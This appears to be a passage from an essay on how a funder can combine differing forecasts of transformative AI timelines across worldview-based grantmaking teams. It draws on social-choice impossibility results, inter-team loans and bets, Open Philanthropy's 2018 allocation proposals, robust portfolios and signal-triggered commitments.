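- Each member of a group ranks options by expected utility, using their own probabilities and their own values.
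- The group also ranks options by expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one set of values.
- Whenever every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.

According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s showed that these assumptions lead to dictatorship when members' beliefs differ, meaning that the group has to adopt one member's preferences and ignore everyone else's. Hylland and Zeckhauser also assumed that the group combines its members' beliefs separately from their values, as a funder does when it pools forecasts first.

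The pot shows roughly why this happens. A funder that gives both teams' goals equal weight loses 2 units in total whether TAI arrives or not, so it rejects the deal whatever probability it uses. It could accept if it adopted the AI team's 80% and gave that team's goals three-quarters of the weight. But another deal might give the AI team 1 unit in either case, and give the health team −10 if TAI comes by 2032 and +4 if it doesn't. The health team expects 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 4 = +1.2, so both teams approve again. At 80%, the funder expects the health team's goals to lose 7.2, so its weighted total is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 7.2 = −1.05 and it rejects the deal. Someone can construct a similar deal for any positive weight on the health team's goals, so this funder can respect every unanimous choice only by ignoring those goals completely.

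The 2025 paper extends the impossibility result to more general preferences, including ones that let the group treat its members' beliefs more flexibly. So a funder can't avoid the result just by using a more elaborate decision rule.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, weaken the Pareto principle instead. They keep Leonard Savage's standard expected utility framework, but require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the choice involves probabilities on which all members agree. The group's values must then be a weighted sum of the members' values, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) likewise report that restricting the principle makes aggregation possible again, because it excludes cases in which differences in belief and taste cancel each other out.

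This result supports pooling beliefs separately from values and using the plain average rather than the geometric mean. It doesn't determine how much weight each forecast should have, so it doesn't single out 35%.

Sharing a probability also doesn't guarantee that people agree for good reasons. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even this restricted principle can force a group to follow preferences that every member would drop after pooling their private information. The two teams that each reached 38% from separate facts both prefer the slow project, because they value it at 123 and the fast one at 100. If they shared their facts, both would raise their probability to 61%, lower their value for the slow project to 78, and switch to the fast one.

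Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a test that a funder can use on a particular deal. They count unanimous approval only if there is some shared belief under which everyone would still approve. Their reason is that trade between people with different tastes is usually welcome, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade between people with contradictory beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. The pot fails this test because the AI team needs a probability above 55% and the health team needs one below 45%.

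Passing the no-betting test isn't enough for a funder that has its own forecast. If the losing team lost 8 units instead of 12, both teams would gain at 50%, so the deal would pass. At the funder's forecast of 35%, however, the AI team's goals would lose 1.7 units on average. The funder should work out each side's gain at 35%, and use the no-betting test only when it has no forecast it trusts.

If every worldview uses the same timeline, differences about TAI can't produce this kind of agreement. That is a strong practical reason to pool the forecasts before bargaining.

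### Trades and bets between worldviews

Teams whose worldviews share a timeline can still gain by trading. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows that a fixed split wastes money when the quality of opportunities changes from year to year. For example, suppose an AI team and a health team each receive $10 million a year. AI grants achieve 3 units per million this year and 2 next year, while health grants achieve 4 this year and 5 next year, each in its own units. With a fixed split, the AI team achieves 50 units over two years and the health team 90. If the health team lends the AI team its $10 million this year and is repaid next year, they achieve 60 and 100, assuming returns don't diminish. Coefficient Giving says its worldviews work on different timescales, so its teams may have many chances to make such loans.

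Loans that run past the possible arrival of TAI need more care. Suppose the AI team borrows $1 million from the health team and promises to repay $1.2 million in 2032. If TAI has arrived by then, the money will be useless to the health team. The health team puts the chance of that at 10%, so it values the repayment at $1.08 million and accepts. The AI team puts it at 60%, so it thinks it will probably never have to make a repayment that matters and gladly agrees. At the funder's forecast of 35%, the repayment is worth only $780,000, and a fair repayment would be about $1.54 million. A shared timeline would have shown the health team that it was asking too little.

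Bets can also make sense when worldviews agree about dates, because money may do more good for a worldview in one future than in another. Suppose a dollar does three units of good for the AI team if TAI comes early and one if it comes late, while for the health team it does one unit if TAI comes early and two if it comes late. The health team agrees to pay the AI team a dollar if TAI comes early, and the AI team agrees to pay the health team a dollar if it comes late. If both teams think early TAI is 35% likely, the AI team's expected gain is 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 1 = 0.4 units and the health team's is 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.95. Both expect to gain at any shared probability between 25% and 67%, so this bet passes the test that the pot fails.

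Lloyd's property rights approach also covers contracts about the future. The main weakness of all such contracts is enforcement, because when a loan falls due, the borrowing team may face a new emergency that it considers more important than repaying. A single foundation can make its teams pay, but separate donors have little recourse. A payment that waits until TAI has arrived may also come too late to help anyone, so the parties need to agree on an earlier sign that will trigger payment.

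### Open Philanthropy's 2018 proposals

In 2018 Open Philanthropy set out how it might divide its money between the three buckets described earlier, one long-term and two near-term. Equal shares were the simplest option, though it called them a blunt and unprincipled approach. It wanted to adjust the shares for three things:

- **Credence:** roughly, the probability that it would endorse a worldview after extensive reflection.
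- **Value at stake:** more money for a worldview under which much more good is possible, though less than MEC would give it.
- **Deals:** the fairness agreements that Cotra described, with set levels of risk at which money would move to or from the long-term bucket.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to fund opportunities that were outstanding by one worldview's standards, even if they looked ordinary by another's. In its example, cage-free campaigns do as much good per dollar as adding five years of human life, while the usual health grant adds one year per $500. A rare health grant that adds two years per dollar is 1,000 times as good as the usual one but less than half as good as the campaigns. Open Philanthropy still thought there was a strong intuitive case for making the grant. A brief chance to influence AI policy before TAI might likewise be worth funding if one of a funder's worldviews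 rates it as outstanding, even if the others rate it poorly.

The organisation also had practical aims. It expected to set aside about 10% for straightforward charity and at least $50 million a year each for science and policy, and to give at least half of all its money to long-term causes. Staff would enter their own judgements and discuss the differences, and the donors would decide.

The deals depend on what each worldview would have expected before learning the facts, and this is hard to determine. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra asked whether there are more animals on factory farms than someone should have predicted at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and whether there are more stars to settle than anyone should have expected. She considered starting the imaginary negotiation in the 1800s, when modern philanthropy began, but thought none of her ideas was decisive.

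Timelines raise the same difficulty. If the parties start from Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of 10% within 20 years, today's forecasts look surprisingly early, which is a reason to give the long-term bucket more money. If they start from the expectation of some 1960s AI researchers that human-level machines would arrive within a generation, TAI is late, and there is a reason to give that bucket less. More generally, the proposals list sensible considerations but no method for weighing them against one another, so a funder could use them to defend almost any split.

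### Portfolios that do tolerably on every timeline

A funder that doesn't trust any probability can look for grants that work reasonably well whenever TAI comes. The table gives invented values for three ways to spend the same budget.

| Project | TAI in 2028 | TAI in 2035 | TAI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency AI policy | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Training new researchers | 10 | 50 | 120 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 60 | 60 | 60 |

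Pandemic preparedness guarantees 60, and no mixture of the three can guarantee more. A funder that gave the dates probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% would expect 77 from training researchers. Choosing the guarantee would mean giving up 17 units of expected value, which may be reasonable if the funder has little confidence in those probabilities.

The weakness is that the answer depends on which dates are on the list. The funder might give TAI next year only a 1% chance. But if that scenario is added, with emergency policy work achieving 30, pandemic preparedness 5 and training nothing, the mixture with the best worst case changes to 86% emergency policy and 14% training, with nothing for pandemics.

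Caution can also bring back misleading agreement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even when everyone shares the same set of beliefs. For example, suppose the AI team and the health team both say only that the probability of early TAI is between 20% and 80%, and each judges a plan by its own worst case. The current plan is worth 10 to the AI team if TAI is early, 10 to the health team if TAI is late, and nothing to either team otherwise. Each team's worst case is therefore 2, so both vote for a safe plan that gives them 3. But the AI team is better off with the safe plan only if the probability is below 30%, and the health team only if it is above 70%. At 50%, each has given up a plan worth 5 for one worth 3. A cautious funder should combine the teams' values first, then apply its caution once to the whole portfolio.

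### Commitments that depend on a sign

The funder can leave the forecast unsettled and decide now what it will do when it knows more. It might agree to move a specified sum if an independent evaluator finds, by the end of 2028, that an AI system has passed a named test.

Assume the test result has a 70% chance of appearing if TAI will arrive by 2032 and a 10% chance if it won't. The funder starts with a 35% probability of TAI by 2032, so the chance of seeing the result is 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 31%. If the result appears, the probability of TAI by 2032 rises to 79% and the fast project is better. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 15% and the slow project is better. Waiting for the result is worth 148 units on average, compared with 130 for choosing the slow project today. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces what the projects achieve by more than about 12%.

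This also narrows the disagreement between the teams. If the result doesn't appear, one team's estimate falls from 60% to 33% and the other's from 10% to 4%, so both choose the slow project. If it does appear, they still disagree, because the more sceptical team's estimate rises only to 44%, below the 50% at which it would switch. For the commitment to hold, that team would have to accept the funder's shared forecast or agree beforehand to be bound by the result.

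A commitment to move money when a particular sign appears can fail because the sign may be ambiguous or arrive too late. If a funder had promised last spring to move money once AI made programmers three times as productive, it would have had to do so according to the estimate of Anthropic's staff but not according to METR's. To be usable, a commitment must specify what will be measured, who will measure it, the threshold, the deadline and how much money will move. It should also cover what happens if a company keeps the relevant data secret, as Anthropic did with part of METR's report.
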